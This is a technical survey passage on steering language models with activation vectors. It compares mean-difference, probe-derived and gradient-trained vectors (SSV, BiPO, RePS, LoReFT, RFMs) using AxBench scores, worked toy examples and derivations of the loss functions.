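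The remaining possible causes are the size of the push in training and the scaling at test time, and the tuning procedure probably hid the effects of both. Wu, Arora and colleagues tuned SSV on detection, so nothing in the tuning favoured a higher learning rate. AUROC depends only on how a vector ranks texts, so multiplying the vector by ten doesn't change the score. A vector far too short to steer can therefore still detect concepts very well, as SSV did.

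The benchmark's one experiment on scaling at test time compared two ways of finding the highest score for SAE directions, and they gave steering scores of 0.165 and 0.152. This doesn't answer the question for SSV, because SAE directions have length 1, so counting the length twice doesn't affect them.

### Sampling the strength during training

Wu, Yu and colleagues introduced what they call factor sampling for their 2025 vectors. During training, they add $\alpha w$ instead of $w$, drawing $\alpha$ at random from the even numbers from 2 to 20. At test time, they try 14 factors from 2 to 50 and multiply the vector only by the factor, not by a detection score.

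This makes each update change the push much more. The gradient with respect to $w$ is $\alpha$ times the gradient at the residual stream, but AdamW removes most of that scaling, so $w$ still moves by about the learning rate and the push $\alpha w$ moves by about $\alpha$ times as much. On Gemma-2-2B the retuned plain vector had a learning rate of 0.04 and an average factor of 11, so each number in its push could move by 0.44 at the first update, compared with 0.01 for SSV. Both vectors trained for 36 updates. By the same estimate as before, the retuned vector's push could reach a length of about 380, which is in the range of the activations, compared with 9 for SSV.

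Sampling also trains the vector at most of the strengths that the test searches over. Training at a single fixed strength only shows that the vector works at that strength.

The published test of factor sampling used only three development concepts. Tuning scores varied far more from one setting to another without sampling than with it, so sampling makes a good setting easier to find. The test didn't measure how well the best vector trained without sampling would score on the full benchmark.

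*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes SSV's failure to its fixed strength. The paper lists a "fixed unit factor" vector with scores of 0.072 and 0.024, directly under the retuned one with 0.663 and 0.788. The low scores are SSV's, copied from AxBench, and that vector also had a different learning rate and tuning target, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength. The paper's own experiments on strength, described below, are better evidence.

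### Paired answers and BiPO

For preference training, Wu, Yu and colleagues replaced AxBench's unmatched examples with pairs of answers to the same instruction. In one pair for the concept of online gambling, the instruction is to list minor houses from *A Song of Ice and Fire*. The steered answer compares the houses to slot machines and roulette chips, and the ordinary answer is a plain list.

Wu, Yu and colleagues changed the data again for the larger Gemma-3 models. AxBench assigns each concept to text, code or mathematics and takes its training instructions from that genre, but the test instructions are ordinary user requests. Steering scores differed a lot between genres, and the team suspected that this mismatch was the cause. They therefore drew all training instructions from the text genre.

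A training objective can compare two answers to the same instruction. BiPO was an early objective of this kind for steering vectors. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* after a mean-difference vector failed. They gave Llama-2-7B-chat a multiple-choice question about whether to keep a buried hoard of gold secret, forced the answer "(A)", to keep it secret, and added a wealth-seeking vector extracted at answer letters like that one. The model then said it could not recommend claiming the wealth. They concluded that the activation at the answer letter may not represent the model's behaviour when it writes. This is a single example, but it bears on the assumption behind all extracted vectors, that a direction found in finished text will also produce such text.

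BiPO trains on the probabilities of whole answers. Let $y_T$ be the answer with the target behaviour and $y_O$ the opposite answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = -\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta\left[\log\frac{p_{dv}(y_T)}{p(y_T)} - \log\frac{p_{dv}(y_O)}{p(y_O)}\right]\right)$$

Here $p_{dv}$ is the model with $dv$ added, $p$ is the unsteered model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. $d$ is chosen at random to be +1 or −1 at each step. When $d$ is +1, the loss falls as the vector makes the target answer more probable and the opposite answer less probable. When $d$ is −1, the vector is subtracted and the answers swap roles, so a single vector is trained to steer in both directions.

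Both ratios compare the steered model with the unsteered one. This works badly when the wanted answer is very improbable to begin with. Suppose both answers in the gambling example are 50 tokens long and have these log-probabilities (natural logarithms, summed over the tokens):

| | Unsteered model | With the vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with gambling | −150 | −100 |
| Ordinary answer | −50 | −75 |

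The vector has raised the log-probability of the gambling answer by 50 and lowered that of the ordinary one by 25, a relative gain of 75. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Wu, Yu and colleagues used, the loss is $-\log\sigma(7.5)$, or about 0.0006, so there is almost nothing left for training to correct. Yet under the steered model the ordinary answer is still $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, times as probable as the gambling one.

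That may be why BiPO did well in its original tests on chat models' personas and badly on AxBench. The unsteered model may give a power-seeking answer and a modest one to the same question about equal probability, and then a relative gain for one also makes it the more probable answer. An answer about Westeros full of casino metaphors starts out much less probable than an ordinary answer, so it can gain probability relative to the ordinary one and still be less probable.

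Another possible cause is that Wu, Yu and colleagues trained BiPO vectors at a fixed strength of 1, the same strength used to train SSV, while they trained their other vectors with sampled strengths. They say they chose BiPO's factors to suit it, but they don't report results for BiPO with sampled strengths. Its average of 0.192 therefore reflects both the reference to the unsteered model and the fixed strength, and we don't know how much each contributed.

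### The RePS loss, term by term

RePS drops the reference to the unsteered model from the comparison. Its loss adds a term for the model with the vector applied and a term for the model with the vector's direction removed. Write $y^c$ for the answer with the concept, $y$ for the ordinary answer and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in it. The first comparison is

$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{steer}}(y^c \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_{\text{steer}}(y \mid x)$$

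Here $p_{\text{steer}}$ is the model with $\alpha w$ added, at a randomly sampled positive factor. Dividing by the number of tokens keeps long answers from losing only because they are long. The weight is

$$\beta^{+} = \max\big(\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y^c \mid x),\; 1\big)$$

so the answer with the concept counts for more when the unsteered model finds it less probable than the ordinary one.

The second comparison uses the model with the direction removed:

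$$\Delta^{-} = \frac{\beta^{-}}{|y|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y^c|}\log p_{\text{null}}(y^c \mid x)$$

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The weight $\beta^{-}$ is defined like $\beta^{+}$ but with the two answers swapped. It usually equals 1, because the ordinary answer is nearly always the more probable one. The removal step is called nulling. In the two-number model above, the activation (10, 10) has a dot product of 14 with $w$, so nulling gives (10, 10) − 14 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2), whose dot product with $w$ is zero. Nulling leaves the activation (−5, 0) unchanged because its dot product with $w$ is negative. BiPO subtracts the same vector from every activation, whereas nulling removes only as much of the direction as the activation contains.

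The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log\sigma(\Delta^{+}) - \log\sigma(\Delta^{-})$$

In the gambling example, the weight $\beta^{+}$ is −50 + 150 = 100. Under steering, the log-probabilities per token are −2 for the gambling answer and −1.5 for the ordinary one, so $\Delta^{+}$ = 100 × (−2) + 1.5 = −198.5, and the first term of the loss is about 198.5. Without the weight, $\Delta^{+}$ would be −0.5 and the first term would be about 0.97. If nulling returns the model to its unsteered probabilities, $\Delta^{-}$ = −1 + 3 = 2 and the second term is only about 0.13.

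In this example, RePS is close to ordinary likelihood training because the weight is so large that almost the whole loss comes from the log-probability of the answer with the concept. The ordinary answer contributes 1.5 out of 198.5. This assumes that the weight uses total log-probabilities, as the printed formula does. With averages per token, the weight would be 2 and the first term about 2.6, so the answer with the concept would still contribute most of the loss.

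Wu, Yu and colleagues found that RePS vectors and likelihood vectors for the same concept have high cosine similarity and promote and suppress similar output words. Their effects differ more when the steering factor is too large. For a concept about enjoyable experiences, at a factor of 40, the RePS vector produced ungrammatical but recognisable phrases about joy, while the likelihood vector produced mostly commas, scattered short words and "joyful". The judge's fluency ratings for the two kinds of vector nevertheless followed similar trends.

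RePS takes more compute to train. On Gemma-2-2B, the chosen settings were 18 sweeps over the 72 pairs for RePS and six sweeps over 72 answers for the plain vector. RePS computes four likelihoods per pair, one for each of two answers under each of two interventions, so it scores 5,184 answers with gradients, 12 times the plain vector's 432. Training takes about 5 to 8 minutes per concept. Some of RePS's advantage could come from the longer training, although 18 sweeps was also tried when tuning the plain vector.

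Little evidence supports the individual parts of the loss. Wu, Yu and colleagues report that they tried training without the negative term and rejected that version after comparing scores on the development concepts, but they give no numbers. They also publish no ablation of the weight $\beta^{+}$.

### Scores by objective and by form

Wu, Yu and colleagues applied the three objectives to three forms of edit: a single vector, rank-4 LoRA and rank-4 LoReFT, where rank 4 means four directions instead of one. LoReFT acts only on the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. The Gemma-3 columns cover 100 concepts, and the other columns cover 500.

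| Form | Objective | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0.217 | 0.179 | – | – |
| Vector | Likelihood | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector | RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.156 | 0.209 | 0.188 | – | – |
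| LoRA | Likelihood | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.549 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| LoRA | RePS | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.633 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
| LoReFT | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.084 | – | – |
| LoReFT | Likelihood | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT | RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| Mean difference | None | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | – | – |

Mean-difference scores exist only for the Gemma-2 models, where the test concepts match. On those models, the RePS vector scored 2.5 and 2.8 times as high as the mean difference at the earlier layers, and 3.4 and 3.9 times as high at the later ones. The plain likelihood vector scored 2.2 to 3.7 times as high. Both ratios grow with depth, as they did for ReFT-r1.

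The likelihood vector scores 0.41 higher on average than the mean difference, and RePS adds another 0.07. Most of the advantage of training therefore comes with the simplest objective, likelihood, provided the vector is trained at a suitable strength.

RePS beat likelihood in 16 of the 18 comparisons, so the improvement is probably real, but it is often small. For the vector on the Gemma-3 models, the gains were 0.011 and 0.041, which are within the run-to-run noise of about 0.05. Wu, Yu and colleagues ran each experiment with a single random seed. Both exceptions used LoReFT, one at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and the other on Gemma-3-12B.

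BiPO failed in all three forms, which is evidence that the objective or its fixed strength caused the failure, and that using a single direction had little to do with it.

The extra capacity of LoRA and LoReFT helped only in some settings. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, both scored about 0.8 with RePS, compared with 0.606 for the vector. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the vector beat both with 0.892, and on Gemma-3-27B it scored 1.269 to LoRA's 0.982. LoRA and LoReFT act on the same four layers regardless of the layer listed for a setting, so a late layer does not handicap them. The LoReFT scores on Gemma-3-27B are weak evidence about the method, because Wu, Yu and colleagues skipped its tuning there as requiring too much compute.

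### Rank-one vectors in 2026

In *On representation steering* (July 2025), Wu judged that the methods published since AxBench were promising but not breakthroughs and still lagged behind prompting. Later work has kept prompting as the target. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), for example, designs activation steering to mimic what a prompt does and tests it at layer 20 of both Gemma-2 models.

Bao and colleagues improved on the RePS scores with a single direction. Their first change is to treat the push as a product $\alpha v$ and train both the strength $\alpha$ and the direction $v$, which removes the search over steering factors at test time.

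Learning a strength and a direction as a product can be unstable, because changing either one changes the effect of the other. Bao and colleagues analysed the training of very wide models and concluded that the direction's learning rate should shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$ and the strength's should grow like $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the stream. The strength should also start at a constant times $\sqrt{n}$. For Gemma-2-2B, $\sqrt{n}$ is 48. With a constant of 8, one of the settings that worked well, the strength starts at 384 on a random direction of length about 1, so the initial vector is about 384 long, more than forty times the farthest that SSV could move.

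In the search over training settings, the best vectors all had a large initial strength and a higher learning rate for the strength than for the direction. Results varied a lot with these settings, which fits the view that SSV failed because of its scale. Each layer of a model needs one search, and the same settings then work for every concept.

Their second change is to add the vector only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt. The generated tokens still attend to those four positions, so the steering also affects the answer.

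| Steering score | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Qwen2.5-32B, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.322 | – |
| Likelihood, sampled strength | 0.663 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| Likelihood, learned strength | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| Likelihood, learned strength, four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| RePS, sampled strength | 0.756 | 0.892 | 0.947 |
| Preference loss, learned strength | 0.769 | 0.886 | 0.982 |
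| Preference loss, learned strength, four prompt tokens | 0.803 | 0.905 | 1.102 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |

The likelihood rows come closest to isolating the effect of strength. With the same loss, the same kind of data and the same test, learning the strength added 0.073, 0.033 and 0.121 over sampling it. The settings for each method came from separate searches, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled. With the preference loss, learning the strength made hardly any difference on the Gemma models.

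The best prompt-only vector scored 2.7 and 2.8 times as high as the mean difference. On Gemma-2-9B it beat RePS by 0.013, which is well within the noise. On Qwen2.5-32B it scored slightly above prompting, 1.102 to 1.060, but Bao and colleagues could test only 100 concepts there, and the two are about tied.

Bao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write both the ordinary and the steered answers in their preference data. The two answers in each pair come from the same model and respond to the same instruction, as a clean test of the mean difference requires. However, the mean-difference scores in the table are AxBench's old ones, which don't use these pairs.

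All of these scores miss severe damage to accuracy, because AxBench's judge rates whether an answer is on the instruction's topic, not whether it is correct. Bao and colleagues therefore tested vectors for 50 concepts on tinyGSM8K, a small set of school mathematics problems. Gemma-2-9B solved 93% of the problems unsteered, 8.6% with a likelihood vector added at every token, 68.4% with the vector added at four prompt tokens, and 88.6% with a steering prompt. Qwen2.5-32B solved 97%, 6.6%, 78.2% and 93.4% in the same four conditions.

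Steering at every token ruined the arithmetic on models where the same kind of vector scored above 0.8 in AxBench. The four-token version avoided most of this damage but steered the two Gemma models less effectively when the prompts were long. On the mathematics problems, whose prompts average around 1,000 tokens, its steering score on Gemma-2-9B was 0.49, compared with 0.64 for the vector at every token. On Qwen2.5-32B, the four-token version scored higher, at 1.04 compared with 0.75. The mathematics test did not include mean-difference vectors, so it is unknown whether they do less harm at their best strength than trained ones.

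## Why do directions that detect a concept well often steer it badly?

In AxBench, a linear probe's weights detected concepts as well as any other direction but steered less than half as well as the mean difference. The steering strength was chosen separately for each method, so the direction itself is the most likely cause of the gap. A probe is trained to separate two sets of texts, and the weights that do this best can rely heavily on activations that the concept does not affect.

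### How noise gets into a classifier's weights

Suppose that a model's residual stream is only two numbers wide. One of them, the bridge number, is on average 2 higher in texts about the Golden Gate Bridge than in other texts. It also rises with the formality of the text and has some random noise of its own. The other, the formality number, depends on formality alone:

$$\text{bridge number} = 2B + F + e, \qquad \text{formality number} = F$$

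Here $B$ is 1 for a text about the bridge and 0 otherwise, $F$ is formality and $e$ is the random noise. $F$ and $e$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The average activation is then (2, 0) for bridge texts and (0, 0) for the rest, so the mean difference is $\delta = (2, 0)$. Both classes have the same covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

When two classes are normally distributed with a shared covariance, the best linear classifier has the weights

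$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

This classifier subtracts the formality number from the bridge number, which cancels $F$ and leaves $2B + e$. The class means are then 2 apart with a standard deviation of 1, so they are 2 standard deviations apart. Along the mean difference, the class means are also 2 apart, but the standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, so they are only 1.41 standard deviations apart. With equal numbers of each kind of text, the classifier labels 84% of texts correctly, compared with 76% for the mean difference.

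The classifier does better because it uses the formality number, whose average is the same in both classes. Half of the squared length of $w$ (4 out of 8) comes from the weight on that number, so that half is unrelated to the difference between the class means.

Neuroscientists have long faced this problem when decoding brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that raw decoder weights often fall on brain sources that carry no relevant signal, because those sources help cancel correlated noise. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example much like the one above, in which one brain connection equals a behaviour minus some noise and another equals the noise alone. Their sum predicts the behaviour perfectly, so both get the same weight, though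 only the first is related to the behaviour.

Both papers use a correction from Haufe and colleagues (2014), which multiplies a classifier's weights by the covariance of the data. For the bridge classifier, this gives $\Sigma w = \Sigma\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \delta$, which is the mean difference. Correcting an ideal linear probe this way therefore gives the same steering direction as subtracting the means.

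### Steering with the classifier's weights

Suppose we add each vector to the activation of an average text that is not about the bridge, at (0, 0). The table gives the distance from the result to the average bridge text, in standard deviations that account for the covariance. This distance measures how unusual the activation would be for a bridge text.

| Vector added | Resulting activation | Distance from the average bridge text | Classifier's probability of "bridge" |
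|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 2.0 | 12% |
| Mean difference, (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 88% |
| Classifier weights, (2, −2) | (2, −2) | 2.8 | 99.8% |
| Classifier weights × 0.4 | (0.8, −0.8) | 0.9 | 77% |

Adding the full weights makes the classifier almost certain that the text is about the bridge, but moves the activation further from those of real bridge texts. A bridge text at (2, −2) would need formality two standard deviations below average and random noise two standard deviations above average. Later layers would then receive an activation unlike almost any they had processed before, which may be one reason steered text breaks down.

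A smaller step does less harm, but even the best multiple of the weights, 0.4, leaves the activation 0.9 standard deviations from the average activation on bridge text.

The angle between a probe's direction and the mean difference depends on how researchers fit the probe. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that when a classifier is trained by gradient descent from zero weights, on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step is exactly along the mean difference. Later steps can move the direction away from it. A penalty on large weights also keeps the direction close to the mean difference. In the example, a least-squares classifier without a penalty points 45 degrees away from the mean difference. A penalty that adds 1 to each variance in $\Sigma$ reduces the angle to 27 degrees, and one that adds 10 reduces it to 5.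 Results for "a linear probe" in two papers may therefore come from quite different directions.

Real probes also have far more weights to fit than examples. AxBench has 144 examples per concept in at least 2,304 dimensions, so many different linear classifiers can almost always separate the examples perfectly. Much of the probe's direction therefore depends on the regularization penalty and the optimizer rather than on the labels.

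### A theorem in favour of the mean difference

Im and Li also offer a formal argument for the mean difference. They take pairs of activations, $h_+$ from a text with the behaviour and $h_-$ from its partner without it, and look for the fixed vector $v$ that brings each negative activation as close as possible to its positive partner:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$$

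Their theorem states that the mean of the differences, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[h_+ - h_-]$, minimizes this objective. Im and Li prove it by setting the gradient to zero. It also follows from splitting the error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(v) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu - v \rVert^2$$

The cross term vanishes because $h_+ - h_- - \mu$ averages to zero. Only the last term depends on $v$, and it is zero exactly when $v = \mu$. Any other vector increases the total by its squared distance from the mean difference, which is 4 for the classifier weights in the example.

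The theorem is correct, but it only describes where activations lie. The objective leaves out the later layers and the text the model goes on to write. It counts an error of a given size equally in every direction, although some directions may affect the later layers strongly and others not at all.

The gradient-trained RePS vectors show how much this omission matters. They steered more than twice as well as the mean difference, even though the theorem implies that no fixed vector, trained or not, can beat the mean difference on this objective. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes a related failure, in which a concept is present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output, and steering with the mean difference has no effect.

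The theorem also covers only shifts from negative to positive activations. Adding (2, 0) to an average text that is already about the bridge moves it from (2, 0) to (4, 0), which is as far from the average bridge text as an ordinary text is, but in the opposite direction.

### Im and Li's experiments

Im and Li compared four ways of extracting a vector from the same contrastive pairs, applying each vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B chat. Two were the mean difference and a linear classifier. The other two used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variation in a set of points. One applied PCA to the differences within pairs and the other to the activations themselves.

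The test covered seven behaviours, including refusal, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) and wealth-seeking. On two-option multiple-choice questions, the measure was the probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. The multiplier, between 0.5 and 3, was chosen on validation questions, and the reported results are from held-out ones. For open-ended questions the multipliers were +1 and −1, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, from 0 to 10. The table averages the results over the seven behaviours.

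| Vector | Probability when added (%) | Probability when subtracted (%) | Difference | Open-ended rating, added minus subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 71.1 | 22.6 | 48.5 | 1.09 |
| Classifier | 56.2 | 33.1 | 23.1 | 1.65 |
| PCA of differences | 53.0 | 41.5 | 11.4 | −0.05 |
| PCA of activations | 53.0 | 44.8 | 8.2 | 0.24 |

On the multiple-choice questions, the mean difference was the best vector for steering every behaviour in both directions. The PCA vectors hardly worked. For refusal, adding the PCA vector from the pair differences gave a probability of 64.5%, and subtracting it gave 63.0%. In Im and Li's plot of the corrigibility activations, the positive and negative examples differed in a direction almost perpendicular to this vector. PCA finds the direction in which activations vary most, which is often unrelated to the behaviour.

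The open-ended results are less favourable to the theorem than Im and Li's summary suggests. The mean difference did best on four behaviours and the classifier on three, but the classifier's wins were larger, so its average is higher. On corrigibility, the classifier moved the rating by 7.58 points and the mean difference by 2.28. Some of the mean difference's wins were tiny. For example, its refusal vector gave a rating of 10 when added and 9.6 when subtracted, so subtracting it barely reduced refusals. GPT-4 rated only the behaviour, so these scores would not reflect a loss of fluency.

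The vectors also differ in length, so the multiple-choice results may reflect steering strength as much as direction. Following Li and colleagues, Im and Li scaled the classifier vector to the standard deviation of the activations along its own direction. Classifiers tend to favor directions in which the activations vary little, so this rule tends to give a short vector. In the bridge example its length would be 1, half that of the mean difference. Im and Li's plots show that for corrigibility the two vectors pointed in similar directions but the classifier's was much shorter, and a multiplier of at most 3 may not have made up for the difference in length. A fairer test would scale every vector to length 1, as *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) does, and then search over a wide range of strengths.

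Length may also explain the results on questions where the unsteered model already preferred the answer with the behaviour. Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for all seven behaviours, by 27 percentage points on average and by 53 on survival instinct. The classifier vector raised it for all seven, by 8 points on average. Im and Li attribute the drop to the mean difference's objective, which only requires a vector that moves negative examples. The mean difference still steered better over all questions because it helped so much on those where the model had not already preferred the answer with the behaviour.

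### Choosing a direction without knowing how the model reads the concept

Another argument for the mean difference partly accounts for how the rest of the model uses the activations. Marks and Tegmark (2023) had shown that adding the mean-difference direction can change a transformer's behaviour effectively, and Belrose offered a theoretical explanation in a blog post for the research group EleutherAI. She assumes that the model computes the concept from its activations $h$ with some linear function, a weighted sum $\beta \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $\beta$ is unknown. The model's concept may not match our labels exactly, for example because the labellers had misconceptions. Her only other assumption is that this function's output predicts our labels better than a constant guess would.

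It follows that $\beta \cdot \delta > 0$, so adding the mean difference always moves the model's reading in the right direction. The proof is by contradiction. If the reading were on average no higher for positive texts than for negative ones, then for the usual convex losses, replacing each reading with its class average could not increase the loss. Replacing both class averages with the overall average could not increase it either, because the classes were tied or in the wrong order. A constant guess would then do at least as well as the reading, which contradicts the assumption that the reading does better than any constant guess.

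No other direction has this guarantee. If a direction has any component perpendicular to $\delta$, pushing along it lowers the model's reading for some allowed $\beta$. The bridge example shows how this can happen with the classifier's direction. Each row of the table covers a different way later layers might detect the bridge, and gives the change in their reading for a push of length 1.

| Reading used by later layers | Push along the mean difference | Push along the classifier weights |
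|---|---|---|
| Bridge number − formality number | 1 | 1.41 |
| Bridge number | 1 | 0.71 |
| Bridge number + 2 × formality number | 1 | −0.71 |

If later layers cancel out formality as the classifier does, the classifier's direction is the most efficient one for steering. But if they read the concept as the last row describes, adding the classifier's weights makes them detect less of the bridge. The mean difference always works, but it may not be the best choice for a particular model.

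The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect. A readout of the concept can satisfy the assumptions but respond so weakly that no push of tolerable size changes the text. The worst case includes readouts barely better than guessing, which a well-trained model may never use. The argument also ignores steering's side effects on everything else that later layers compute.

Belrose adds that if $\beta$ is known, the best direction is $\beta$. This seems to us to best reconcile the theory with the AxBench results. Training can move a vector towards whatever the later layers respond to, while the mean difference is a safe choice for someone who has only activations and labels.

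The mean difference is also the right direction for removing a concept. EleutherAI's earlier work on LEACE, a method for erasing concepts from activations, shows that neutralizing the mean-difference direction is both necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly available information about a binary concept. In the example, removing that direction leaves the formality number, which can't be used to distinguish bridge texts from others. Removing the classifier's direction instead leaves the two groups separated by 0.9 standard deviations, enough for a new classifier to label about 67% of texts correctly. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the usual way of steering to remove a concept is a special case of this kind of optimal erasure.

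### Concept vectors from Recursive Feature Machines

The strongest evidence for learning a direction from labels comes from work on Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs), which fit a nonlinear predictor to the activations and extract a direction from it. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which later appeared in *Science* (2026). The method works in four steps:

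1. Fit a kernel ridge regression to the activations and their labels. This predictor scores a new activation by its similarity to the training examples.
2. Compute the predictor's gradient at every training example, which shows the direction in which its score rises fastest there.
3. Combine the gradients into a matrix, the average gradient outer product, and use it to stretch the activation space along the directions that affect the score most.
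4. Refit the predictor in the stretched space and repeat, for eight rounds in these experiments. The main axis of the final matrix is the concept vector.

The matrix in step 3 is

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(h_i)\,\nabla f(h_i)^{\top}$$

where $f$ is the predictor and $n$ the number of examples. If $f$ were linear with weights $w$, every gradient would equal $w$ and the main axis of $M$ would be $w$ itself. An RFM is thus a probe that can also handle nonlinear boundaries, and nothing in its construction prevents it from using noise as the bridge classifier does. It never runs the language model backwards, so it belongs with the extraction methods.

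Beaglehole and colleagues compared how well RFM, linear regression, logistic regression, PCA and mean-difference vectors steer Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to translate. For programming languages, they asked the model to rewrite a Python program, added a JavaScript vector at every layer, and had GPT-4o rate the result from 1 to 5. RFM did best overall, linear and logistic regression also beat the mean difference, and PCA produced no valid translations. To check GPT-4o's ratings, they ran 15 of the programs that had received the top rating. Fourteen worked, and the other did after they removed a stray bracket. All five methods succeeded at translating between human languages, with similar ratings.

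This reverses the ranking of probes and the mean difference in AxBench and in Im and Li, but on only one kind of task. The researchers invented the method that did best, and they steered every layer at once, which differs greatly from steering one. They also found that leaving out the classifier's constant term gave better steering vectors, so they had adjusted the fitting procedure for steering rather than detection. The strength of their penalty on large weights may also matter, for the reason given above.

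An RFM has no consistent advantage at detection. On ToxicChat, a set of toxic and harmless user messages, single-layer linear regression beat single-layer RFM on all three models that Beaglehole and colleagues tested. They do not claim that detection explains steering, and they find it surprising that a classification vector can make a model switch from English to Chinese, because telling the two languages apart is trivial and requires no knowledge of translation. They sketch an example in which a linear boundary easily separates two classes, but the shift that maps one class onto the other runs in a direction along which the classes overlap. They consider it an open question why the separating direction and the mapping direction so often agree well enough for steering.

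RFMs can also learn from graded labels, such as one- to five-star product reviews, whereas the mean difference needs two groups. Using a vector learned from such reviews, Beaglehole and colleagues gradually moved the model's own ratings from the lowest score to the highest.

The choice of activations can matter more than the formula applied to them. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B towards 512 concepts, such as a fear of marriage or an expert in some field. Some of their prompts began with an instruction to adopt the concept and others did not. They kept the prompts and the RFM algorithm fixed and varied only which of the four tokens that introduce the assistant's turn they read the activation from. The share of concepts they steered successfully was as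 follows.

| Concepts | Marker that opens the header | The word "assistant" | Marker that closes the header | Newline | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 9.3% | 10.3% | 12.1% | 72.7% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 78.8% | 99.0% | 96.9% | 99.0% |
| All five classes | 61.3% | 26.6% | 49.3% | 39.9% | 78.2% |

The last column uses the token that attends most to the instruction at each layer. Choosing the token where activations with and without the instruction differed most in size worked less well, perhaps because some of that difference comes from things other than the concept, such as the token's position in the prompt.

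The same variation affects the labels. An instruction to fear snakes may strongly affect the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" and hardly affect the answer to "What color is the sky?", yet a classifier is ordinarily trained with a label of 1 for both prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced these labels with the chosen token's attention to the instruction, which raised RFM's success rate above 90%. The new labels also improved linear regression, though RFM remained the best method.

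Choosing the token by attention brought similar gains for the mean difference, PCA and both kinds of regression, so when published scores for a probe and a mean difference differ, part of the gap may come from which tokens the researchers read. It is unknown how RFM vectors compare with ReFT-r1 or RePS, because none of these RFM comparisons included a gradient-trained vector, and a success rate on 512 personas, moods and fears cannot be converted into an AxBench score.

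## How many examples does each method need?

In the AxBench tables, every method that learned from examples had the same 144 per concept, 72 of them positive. Someone steering a new behaviour may have far fewer or far more, and the methods could then rank differently. A mean-difference vector usually changes little after about 100 pairs. Training has produced working vectors from a single example, but not reliably. We have no curve of steering score against number of examples for ReFT-r1 or RePS, so we have only indirect evidence for comparing how much data trained and mean-difference vectors need.

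### Why an average settles

A mean-difference vector is an average, so ordinary statistics describes what happens as the data grow. Write $d_i$ for the activation difference in pair $i$, $\mu$ for the value that the average would reach with unlimited pairs, and $\sigma^2$ for the average squared distance of a single $d_i$ from $\mu$. If the pairs are independent, the vector $v_N$ made from $N$ pairs has the expected squared error

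$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert v_N - \mu \rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

The error therefore shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so using four times as many pairs halves it.

*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves this law for the related case where the concept examples are fixed and the $N$ examples without the concept are random. It finds the same rate for the two linear classifiers it analyses, so vectors derived from probes should converge at a similar rate.

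When the examples do not come in pairs, both averages add error, and the squared error is $\sigma_+^2/n_+ + \sigma_-^2/n_-$. Adding more of only the kind that is easier to collect soon stops helping. With ten examples of each kind and equal scatter, adding 10,000 negatives only halves the squared error, because the error from the ten positives stays the same.

Pairing helps more. If the activations of the two answers in a pair have equal scatter and correlation $\rho$, the squared error is $2\sigma_+^2(1-\rho)/N$. At $\rho = 0.8$, 20 pairs give the same squared error as 100 unpaired examples of each kind.

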